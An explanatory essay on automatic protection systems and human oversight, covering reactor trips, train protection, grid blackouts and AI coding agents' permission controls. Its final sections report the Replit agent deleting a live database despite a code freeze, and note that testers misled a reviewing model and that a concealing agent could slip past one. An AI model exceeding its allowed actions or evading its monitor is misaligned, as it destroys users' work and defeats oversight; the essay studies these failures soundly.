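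A reactor is harder to make safe. Shutting it down ends fission, the splitting of atoms that produces most of its heat, within seconds. But the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps decaying, and at first this produces about 6% as much heat as the reactor did before shutdown. If a reactor was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, about 180 megawatts remain, enough to boil away roughly 80 litres of water a second. After a day, the decay still produces around 15 megawatts. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

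### From sensor to falling rod

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one common design in a training manual, *Reactor Protection System* (2008). Electromagnets hold control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep fission going, above the reactor core. If the pressure of the cooling water rises too far, the system works as follows:

1. Four sensors measure the pressure, each for its own channel. The equipment that runs the plant from day to day uses different sensors, so a fault there should not affect the protection system.
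2. Each channel compares its reading with a limit of 2,400 pounds per square inch. An alarm sounds at 2,350, which may give operators time to correct the problem themselves.
3. If at least two channels reach the limit, the system cuts the current that keeps a set of circuit breakers closed. Both channels must detect the same problem, so one high-pressure signal and one low-water signal do not count as two.
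4. The breakers open and cut the power to the electromagnets.
5. The rods fall into the core and stop the fission.

If the protection system loses all power, the breakers open and the rods fall, shutting down the reactor. Losing one of the system's four power supplies should neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

The limit on reactor power is also unusual because it moves, staying about ten percentage points above the current power level. It falls automatically when power falls, but when operators want to raise power, they have to press a button several times along the way to raise the limit. This avoids the problem Citigroup had in 2020, when it loosened a trading limit during a crisis and forgot to tighten it again.

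### Voting and its weakness

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, and the failures are independent. With two-out-of-four voting, the automatic trip fails only if at least three channels fail:

*4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or 4 in a million*

Suppose each channel also has a 1% chance of giving a false signal in some period. A false trip needs at least two false signals at once:

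*6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000*

| Signals needed | Trip fails in an emergency | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |

A two-out-of-four system has twice as many false trips as a two-out-of-three system, but it fails to trip when needed about 75 times less often. The fourth channel also makes testing easier, because staff can switch one channel off and the other three still work as a two-out-of-three system. According to the NRC manual, plants keep only one bypass key for each kind of trip, so that nobody can switch off the same trip in two channels at once.

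False trips are expensive. A plant that produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity loses nearly $1 million of sales for each day it is shut down, at $40 a megawatt-hour. Its sudden disconnection also strains the power grid, where automatic protection systems can spread a failure.

The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable several channels at once. If 1 in 20 channel failures came from something that disabled all four channels, such as a badly calibrated batch of sensors, the trip would fail about 500 times in a million instead of 4. Adding more channels of the same kind would barely help.

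NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System* used American records from 1984 to 1998 to estimate how often the automatic trip would fail when needed. It estimated about seven failures per million demands, about 99% of them from common causes, in which a single problem disables several components. The study then added an operator who would fail to press the manual trip button 1% of the time. If the button were entirely independent of the automatic system, this would cut the chance of failure by 99%. The estimates fell by only 13% to 78%, depending on the design, presumably because the button relies on some of the same equipment.

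### The first 30 minutes

Designers of nuclear plants generally don't rely on operators to make the plant safe immediately after a fault. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's principle for power reactors is that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts. International guidance uses a similar period for control-room actions and gives an hour as an example for actions elsewhere in the plant.

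The rule mostly affects equipment size. If an emergency cooling system has to supply 50 litres of water a second, its tank must hold at least 90,000 litres so that nobody needs to refill it within half an hour. If operators then need ten minutes to carry out a task, the plant has to remain safe for at least 40 minutes without them.

The number reflects a judgement that operators are most likely to make mistakes at the start, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic study of how quickly they respond. Unlike the five-second rule proposed for weapons, which would make a machine wait for a person, this rule has the machine keep the plant safe while people work out what has happened. Owners of older plants can depart from the rule if they justify doing so, and ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks like the crane driver's.

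Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. ONR says they should be able to start a safety system by hand, but not switch off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. Two American accidents show why ONR treats starting and stopping differently.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape as steam.

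A light on the control panel showed that the valve no longer had the electric power that opened it, so operators assumed it was shut. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. That level was rising even though the reactor was losing water, because steam bubbles were pushing water from the reactor into the tank.

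Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so about two and a half minutes later they turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. More than 100 alarms went off before or soon after they did this. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted.

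Investigators concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on. The operators were following their training, but it did not cover this situation, and the instrument readings were misleading. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on health, according to the NRC.

Under ONR's principle, operators could not have throttled the pumps while the protection system was still signalling them to run. The NRC responded at the time by instructing operators not to rely on the pressurizer level alone and to restart the emergency pumps if the water came too close to boiling.

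### Salem

On 22 February 1983, the water in a steam generator at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey fell too low, and the protection system correctly signalled for a shutdown. Either of two breakers could have shut the reactor down, but neither opened. An operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later because the water level was falling fast.

Nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed, although the computer had recorded the failure. Staff restarted the reactor, and three days later both breakers failed again. This time 25 seconds passed before operators shut it down. It was the first time a US commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*.

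Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal used only one, which opened the breaker when it lost power. This design was safe in a power failure, but it could still fail mechanically, and the device's latch had jammed on both breakers. The manual switch also activated the other device, an electromagnet that opened the breaker when it received power.

NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) identified wear as the most probable cause of the breaker failure and said poor maintenance and lubrication would have made the wear worse. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. The owners had some warning, because single breakers had failed at Salem's other reactor in August 1982 and January 1983.

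The reactor was at 20% power or less both times, and neither failure damaged it. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, estimated about a 0.2% chance of core damage for each event. In the worst case at full power, operators could have had about 90 seconds to act. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice*.

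Salem's operators had not usually pressed the manual trip as soon as an alarm called for a shutdown. The NRC now required them to do so "without delaying to evaluate the overall plant status", accepting that this would cause a few unnecessary shutdowns. Salem's operators only needed to know that the system had called for a stop, whereas those at Three Mile Island had to work out how much water was in the reactor. It is much easier to rely on people for the first task, even at short notice.

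The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* reports that the regulator also required changes at other plants. On reactors of Salem's type, the automatic signal now had to operate both devices on each breaker. All plants had to test their different trip mechanisms separately and analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting. On 22 February, Salem's staff had plenty of time to decide whether to restart, but they did not check whether the automatic trip had worked.

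### Digital protection

Plants are replacing older electronics with computers, which can introduce a new common cause of failure. If all four channels run the same software, a programming mistake can make them all fail together, just as one faulty CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers.

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed safety reports from American plants for 2016 to 2023. It found 43 failures of digital equipment, 20 of them related to software. Such failures made up 1.4% of all reports in 2016 and 5.6% in 2023. They caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about one in 18 of the total.

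These figures cover the computers that control turbines and water supply as well as those that protect the reactor, so they do not show how often digital protection would fail in an emergency. Liu and colleagues say the records are not good enough to calculate ordinary failure rates, partly because they often omit how many devices were in use and how often plants needed them to operate.

### Braking a train in time

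Railways have long used brakes that apply automatically when something breaks. On most trains, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so if the train splits in two, the pressure drops and both halves stop.

The dead-man's control applies the same idea to the driver, who has to keep a handle or pedal pressed. If the driver collapses and lets go, the train brakes. But the control detects only whether something is pressing the handle or pedal. At Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal down. The train derailed on a bend, killing seven people. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a regular prompt, but a driver can respond while ignoring the signals.

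Automatic train protection monitors the train's speed and the distance to the next place where it must stop. The driver controls the train, and the computer intervenes only if the train is going too fast to stop in time. This reverses the usual form of supervisory control, in which a person supervises a machine.

The computer needs to know the stopping distance:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

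Suppose a passenger train is travelling at 40 metres a second (144 km/h), its brakes take three seconds to act, and it then slows by 0.8 metres a second every second:

*40 × 3 + 40² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 120 + 1,000 = 1,120 metres*

The computer repeats this for every point on the approach to produce a braking curve, which gives the highest safe speed at each distance. The limit for this train is about 94 km/h with 500 metres left and about 38 km/h with 100 metres left. If the train exceeds the limit, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes.

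Without this protection, a driver who brakes ten seconds late because he is reading a message would pass the red signal at about 90 km/h and stop 400 metres beyond it.

The braking curve has to allow for poor brakes and slippery rails. Too large a margin slows trains unnecessarily and lets fewer use the line, but with too small a margin a train may not stop in time. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, a train slid past the place where it should have stopped and hit another, killing a passenger, even though the line had automatic protection.

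### Chatsworth and positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a freight train. Twenty-five people died, including the commuter train's driver, and emergency services took 102 injured passengers to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the driver had been distracted by text messages. A dead-man's control could not have prevented the collision, because he was awake and at the controls.

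The NTSB also blamed the lack of positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection. It combines satellite positioning, radio and onboard computers, and would have stopped the train before the red signal. The board had been calling for a system to prevent train collisions since 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013).

About a month after the collision, Congress required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. Railways had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and make their systems work on one another's trains. As the deadline approached, several warned that they would have to suspend services. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. The railways finished in December 2020. In 2015, before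 the work was complete, an Amtrak train took a bend in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. The NTSB found that positive train control would have prevented that accident too.

The railways had reasonable grounds to object to the cost. The system cost them more than $10 billion, and their regulator had estimated in 2010 that costs would be around 20 times the safety benefits. By the NTSB's count, the accidents it could have prevented had killed about 300 people in 50 years. At that rate, spending $10 billion to prevent six deaths a year for 20 years is more than $80 million per death prevented, leaving aside injuries and damage. No railway was likely to spend this much voluntarily while its competitors did not, but the law applied to all of them.

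The safety effect in America is hard to measure because these accidents were already rare and a single bad one can dominate a decade's figures. Positive train control does not prevent most deaths on American railways, which involve trespassers or vehicles at level crossings. The evidence is better in Britain, where a simpler and much cheaper system brakes trains that pass selected red signals or approach them too fast. Railways there had installed it by the end of 2003, and the industry estimated that the risk from trains passing red signals fell by roughly 90% within a few years. Better driver training and other changes made at the same time accounted for some of that improvement.

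## Automatic disconnection in power grids

Shutting down a power grid does much of the harm that its operators are trying to prevent, so a grid has no safe state comparable to a stopped train. Automatic devices instead disconnect individual lines, generators or groups of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. But each device protects only its own equipment, and many devices can each act correctly and still black out a whole region together.

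### Why a grid cannot wait

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The initial fall depends on how much energy the spinning generators hold:

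*fall per second = frequency × power lost ÷ (2 × energy in spinning machines)*

Suppose a grid about the size of Britain's holds 200,000 megawatt-seconds and suddenly loses a 1,000-megawatt power station:

*50 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second*

Without reserves, the frequency would drop to 48.8 Hz in less than ten seconds. During a short circuit, current can jump to many times its normal level, and a protective relay has to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second to prevent damage and keep generators turning in step. The relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they cross preset limits.

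In Britain, the defences against a sudden loss of power act in roughly this order:

| What acts | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Relays on the faulty line | A short circuit | About 0.1 seconds |
| Reserve generators and batteries | Frequency drifts from 50 Hz | About 1 to 10 seconds |
| Load shedding, which cuts off customers | 48.8 Hz, with more stages below | Under a second once triggered |
| Generators' own protection | Around 47 Hz | Seconds |
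| Control room staff | Alarms and phone calls | Minutes |

The first stage of load shedding cuts 5% of demand, and generators have to withstand 47 Hz for 20 seconds, according to Cornwall Insight, a research firm. The grid disconnects customers first because every generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse.

### How correct trips add up

Suppose three lines together carry 900 megawatts into a city, 300 each, and each line's relay trips at 400. Lightning hits one line and its relay disconnects it. The other two now carry 450 each, so a second relay trips to keep its line from overheating. The last line would have to carry all 900, so its relay trips too, and the city loses power even though all three relays worked properly.

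The voting used in reactors would not prevent this, because it guards against wrong readings and these readings were correct. The market makers who stopped trading during the Flash Crash caused a similar problem, since each protected its own firm but together they left nobody to buy.

Restarting a grid is also slow. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't and reconnect other areas gradually, keeping supply and demand in balance at each step (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

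### North America, 14 August 2003

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Its operators did not realise this for almost an hour and a half. With no alarms and out-of-date screens, they had little reason to think anything was wrong.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and their relays disconnected them, though none was carrying more than its emergency limit. The power moved to smaller lines, which also began to fail. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators could not see it on their own systems. Investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider blackout.

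Shortly before 4:06, a relay disconnected another major line, from Sammis to Star, although the line had no short circuit. Such relays divide voltage by current, and a low result normally indicates a fault. Suppose a relay is set to disconnect its line below 80 ohms. When the line carries 1,000 amps at 200,000 volts, the result is 200 ohms. If other lines fail and this one has to carry 2,400 amps while the voltage sags to 180,000 volts, the result is 75 ohms and the relay disconnects it.

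The cascade then spread across the region in about seven minutes, and more than 500 generating units shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. The 1,500 megawatts of load shedding that might have prevented the blackout equalled about 2.4% of the demand lost. FirstEnergy's operators had more than an hour to act before the cascade but lacked the information they needed.

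### Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4:52:33 p.m., and the line's relays cleared the fault normally. Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries and the blackout* reports that within a quarter of a second the Hornsea offshore wind farm, which had been producing 799 megawatts, nonetheless began to lose output, and that a steam turbine at Little Barford power station tripped almost at once.

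Many small generators disconnected too. Their protection was there to detect whether a generator had become cut off from the main grid, where it could endanger repair crews. Some of it responded to a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage, which the lightning had caused. Other devices tripped if the frequency changed by more than 0.125 Hz a second, and the first losses had pushed it slightly past that rate. About a minute later, a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped:

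| Source | Megawatts lost |
|---|---|
| Hornsea | 737 |
| Little Barford steam turbine | 244 |
| Small generators, voltage shift | 150 |
| Small generators, rate of frequency change | 350 |
| Little Barford gas turbine | 210 |
| Total before load shedding | 1,691 |

The system operator had only about 1,000 megawatts of reserve for such an event. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and within 80 seconds of the lightning strike load shedding had disconnected 1.1 million customers, according to Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?*. These customers accounted for about 5% of demand. Control room staff then brought in more generation, and the frequency returned to about 50 Hz within ten minutes of the first losses. The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* says the load shedding arguably saved the system from complete collapse.

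Automatic disconnection was still a crude way to choose who lost power. The devices cut off whole districts, and Newcastle Airport lost power. Dozens of trains in and around London also shut down because of the low frequency, though the railway had not lost its supply. Many could not move until a technician arrived to restart them, as with the computers in the CrowdStrike outage.

*An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) found that widespread disconnection would not have been necessary if more of the reserve the operator had paid for had responded. It also found that protection devices that operated improperly made the event much more severe.

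### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high, a problem load shedding could not solve. The technical account comes from the March 2026 final report by a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Long, lightly loaded lines produce it, and voltage rises unless other equipment absorbs enough. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, all three of Spain's main ways of absorbing it fell short:

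- **Wind and solar plants** absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. If a plant cut its output from 500 to 300 megawatts, it also absorbed 40% less, even if the voltage was already too high.
- **Conventional power stations** had to adjust to the grid's needs, but several large ones reached the required value less than 75% of the time.
- **Shunt reactors**, large coils that absorb reactive power, worked only when staff connected them by hand.

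Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, while the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the panel. Staff could not connect the rest in time.

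| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, losing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnected, losing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
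| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

Each plant that disconnected because of the high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further for the others. Load shedding worked as designed when the frequency fell, but disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more spinning machinery would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

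Some of the 2025 trips were incorrect. The Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage while the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the limits in both countries, according to Modern Power Systems. The panel found that some plants had set their protection to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the short delay that would have let a spike pass. Other plants had almost no margin even if they followed the rules, because Spain let the grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level.

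Full restoration took until about 4 a.m. the next day. Engineers failed to restart several regions from local power stations, so they brought in power from neighbouring areas. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, called the recovery "swift and effective", as González reports, but found that nobody had fully tested the procedure beforehand and that some of the power stations in the plan were unavailable.

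### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid, blamed the blackout on a series of circumstances far beyond the usual safety standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. The large power companies' association blamed Red Eléctrica, saying it had scheduled the year's lowest level of conventional generation for that day and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

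When the panel's report came out, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that it "did not fail" and that the report showed no breach by the company that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). That reads too much into the report, because the panel expressly declined to assign liability.

Power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some plants disconnected too early. But Red Eléctrica relied on switching reactors by hand, and there had been warning signs. Disconnections of generators and customers had risen 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023, according to evidence from a hearing of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house. The rules were also at fault. Most renewable plants had long been required to be able to control voltage, but nobody used this capability,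 as EPRI (2025), an American research institute, pointed out. A solar plant could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still make the problem worse.

In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 against power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). More followed. The CNMC (2026) said that the blackout had many causes and that opening a case did not in itself blame a company for the blackout. By December it had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements that carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). It plans to decide Red Eléctrica's case last.

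The court cases may matter more financially. The oil company Repsol is suing Red Eléctrica and the distribution arms of three power companies for €120 million over damage to five industrial sites (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout*, 2026). While claims of this size are pending, the companies have little reason to admit a mistake.

### More time for people, better rules for machines

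The main changes after 2003 gave operators more time and better information. The task force called for mandatory reliability standards and better training, according to ACHR News' *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout* (2004). The United States later made such standards enforceable. One of them generally requires relays on major lines to tolerate 150% of the line's emergency rating, even when voltage is 15% below normal. In the earlier example, the owner might lower the relay's setting from 80 ohms to 50, so the line would stay connected at 75 while operators moved power elsewhere or cut demand. The line might overheat if they took too long. Another standard requires control rooms to have a separate monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails.

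After the 2019 blackout, Britain mostly improved the rules its automatic systems follow. It sped up a programme to make small generators' protection less sensitive, with new settings that tolerate frequency changes of up to 1 Hz a second, eight times the limit that tripped generators in 2019. The system operator also began buying reserves, largely from batteries, that respond fully within about a second. People continued to make the slower decision about whom to cut off, and National Grid recommended reviewing the list of sites connected to load shedding, according to Networks.online's *Blackout report highlights need for review of security of supply standards*.

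The European panel also wanted machines to handle the fast responses. It recommended switching reactors automatically, making plants adjust to the grid's voltage, and redesigning emergency plans for rapid voltage rises. Two other proposals would give people more time. Keeping Spain's grid below 420 kilovolts would leave a wider margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect, and investigating every unexpected trip would let engineers find bad settings weeks or months before a crisis. The recommendations are voluntary, though Red Eléctrica says Spain has adopted or is adopting many of them.

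Extra safety margins also cost money. The CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because the company had used much more gas-fired generation to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

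## Coding agents and the approval step

Engineers can work out the settings for a power-line relay in advance because it has one job. Writing suitable limits is much harder for an AI coding agent, which can run almost any command a programmer could type. The companies that make coding agents therefore began with human approval, which trading firms had given up long before. By the summer of 2026, many users had switched off the approval step, and the companies were replacing it with other controls.

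### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The agent works in a cycle:

1. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file, changing some code or running a test.
2. The program around the model compares the action with its permission settings. It runs some actions at once and refuses others.
3. For the rest, it shows the programmer the command and waits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets users of its coding agent, Codex, approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.
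4. The program runs the command and passes the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

The programmer can also switch off the approval step. She is then on the loop while she watches the agent work, and out of the loop when she leaves it unattended.

If a fix takes 200 actions of three seconds each, the agent needs ten minutes. If it asks for approval of every action and the user spends 15 seconds on each request, the approvals add 50 minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who thought this defeated the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

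Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with agents, including its own coding agent, Claude Code. Agents typically worked for about 45 seconds without stopping. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

### What people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. These rates do not prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

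Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did not run the command.) Anthropic gave the same commands to a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions:

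| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the model. They caught only six of the 116 that the model missed, so adding their approval as a second check would barely have helped. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Therac-25's operators had likewise fallen into the habit of pressing P to proceed.

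The testers were probably less careful because they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why the reviewing model was becoming the default. But even if people were three times as attentive on their own projects, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

Independent surveys also suggest that many developers approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). This difference remained after the researchers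 adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which might increase both the problems they hear of and the actions they approve.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Judging by Anthropic's test, some of those who said they read carefully probably overestimate how careful they are.

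### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

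Other data partly support this. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted agents in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent was writing all the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed.

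A more worrying possibility is that people stop checking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, two-fifths of practitioners sometimes let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking similar.

The reasons people give for interrupting help decide between the two. In Anthropic's data, the most common was supplying missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding can take minutes to do much damage, but a command that deletes a folder may finish in under a second.

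Experienced users therefore seem to be on the loop for the direction of the work but out of the loop for any single fast command. High-frequency traders supervise their strategies in much the same way, but with automatic limits on each order. Many programmers had removed the approval step without replacing it. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic.

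The company began making its reviewing model the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. Teams and businesses that used it submitted about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most productive users adopted it first. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions.

### What replaces the prompt

Coding tools now combine several controls, which fail in different ways.

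A **sandbox** restricts what the agent can do, such as which folders it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It can stop a harmful action regardless of why the agent proposed it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. At that rate, the login repair would produce about 14 requests instead of 200, and the programmer would spend three and a half minutes on them. But a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and it gives little protection if it is misconfigured.

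An **allow-list** names commands that can run without a request for approval. A narrow rule, such as one for a program that formats code, is fairly safe, but a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is risky because a Python program can do almost anything, including delete files. Anthropic and OpenAI found users with rules this broad, and Claude Code now ignores such rules while the reviewing model is on.

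Some prohibitions are hard to turn into rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the tool's built-in controls. An automated count matched 16.6% of the instructions to a control, and human checks suggested the true share was lower. For example, a permission rule can block a particular command but cannot check whether the code being saved contains a password.

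People are not very good at setting rules in advance either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared standing rules with human approval of each action and with a model that passed doubtful actions to a person. All the participants supervised the same simulated day of an agent's work. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to the approval step.

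A **reviewing model** can judge actions that no simple rule covers. The one in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsiders them. In Anthropic's early tests, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

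In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Careful human review might have caught some of these cases. Anthropic conceded that the reviewing model arguably made oversight worse for people who had been checking every action themselves.

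False alarms do much less harm here than in a nuclear plant, because an agent that is refused usually tries another way. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions that went outside the sandbox. The agent found an alternative for four of them and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Claude Code goes back to asking for human approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

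Trębacz and colleagues warn that a reviewing model is not a guarantee, because testers misled theirs and an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. Both companies also use their own models as reviewers, so one weakness might affect both the agent and its reviewer, just as a shared software fault could affect all four channels of a reactor's protection system.

A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of the work that the user can restore. Restoring it undoes bad edits, including ones that nobody noticed for an hour, but it cannot take back an e-mail or a leaked password. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that performed 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody could undo. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes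 changes to live systems.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

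The main cause was that nothing enforced the freeze, and an agent doing development work could reach the live service's database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible". The model's judgement was also at fault, since its instructions clearly ruled out the deletion. Speed mattered less, because although Lemkin could hardly have interrupted the deletion in time, an enforced freeze would have stopped it however fast the agent worked.

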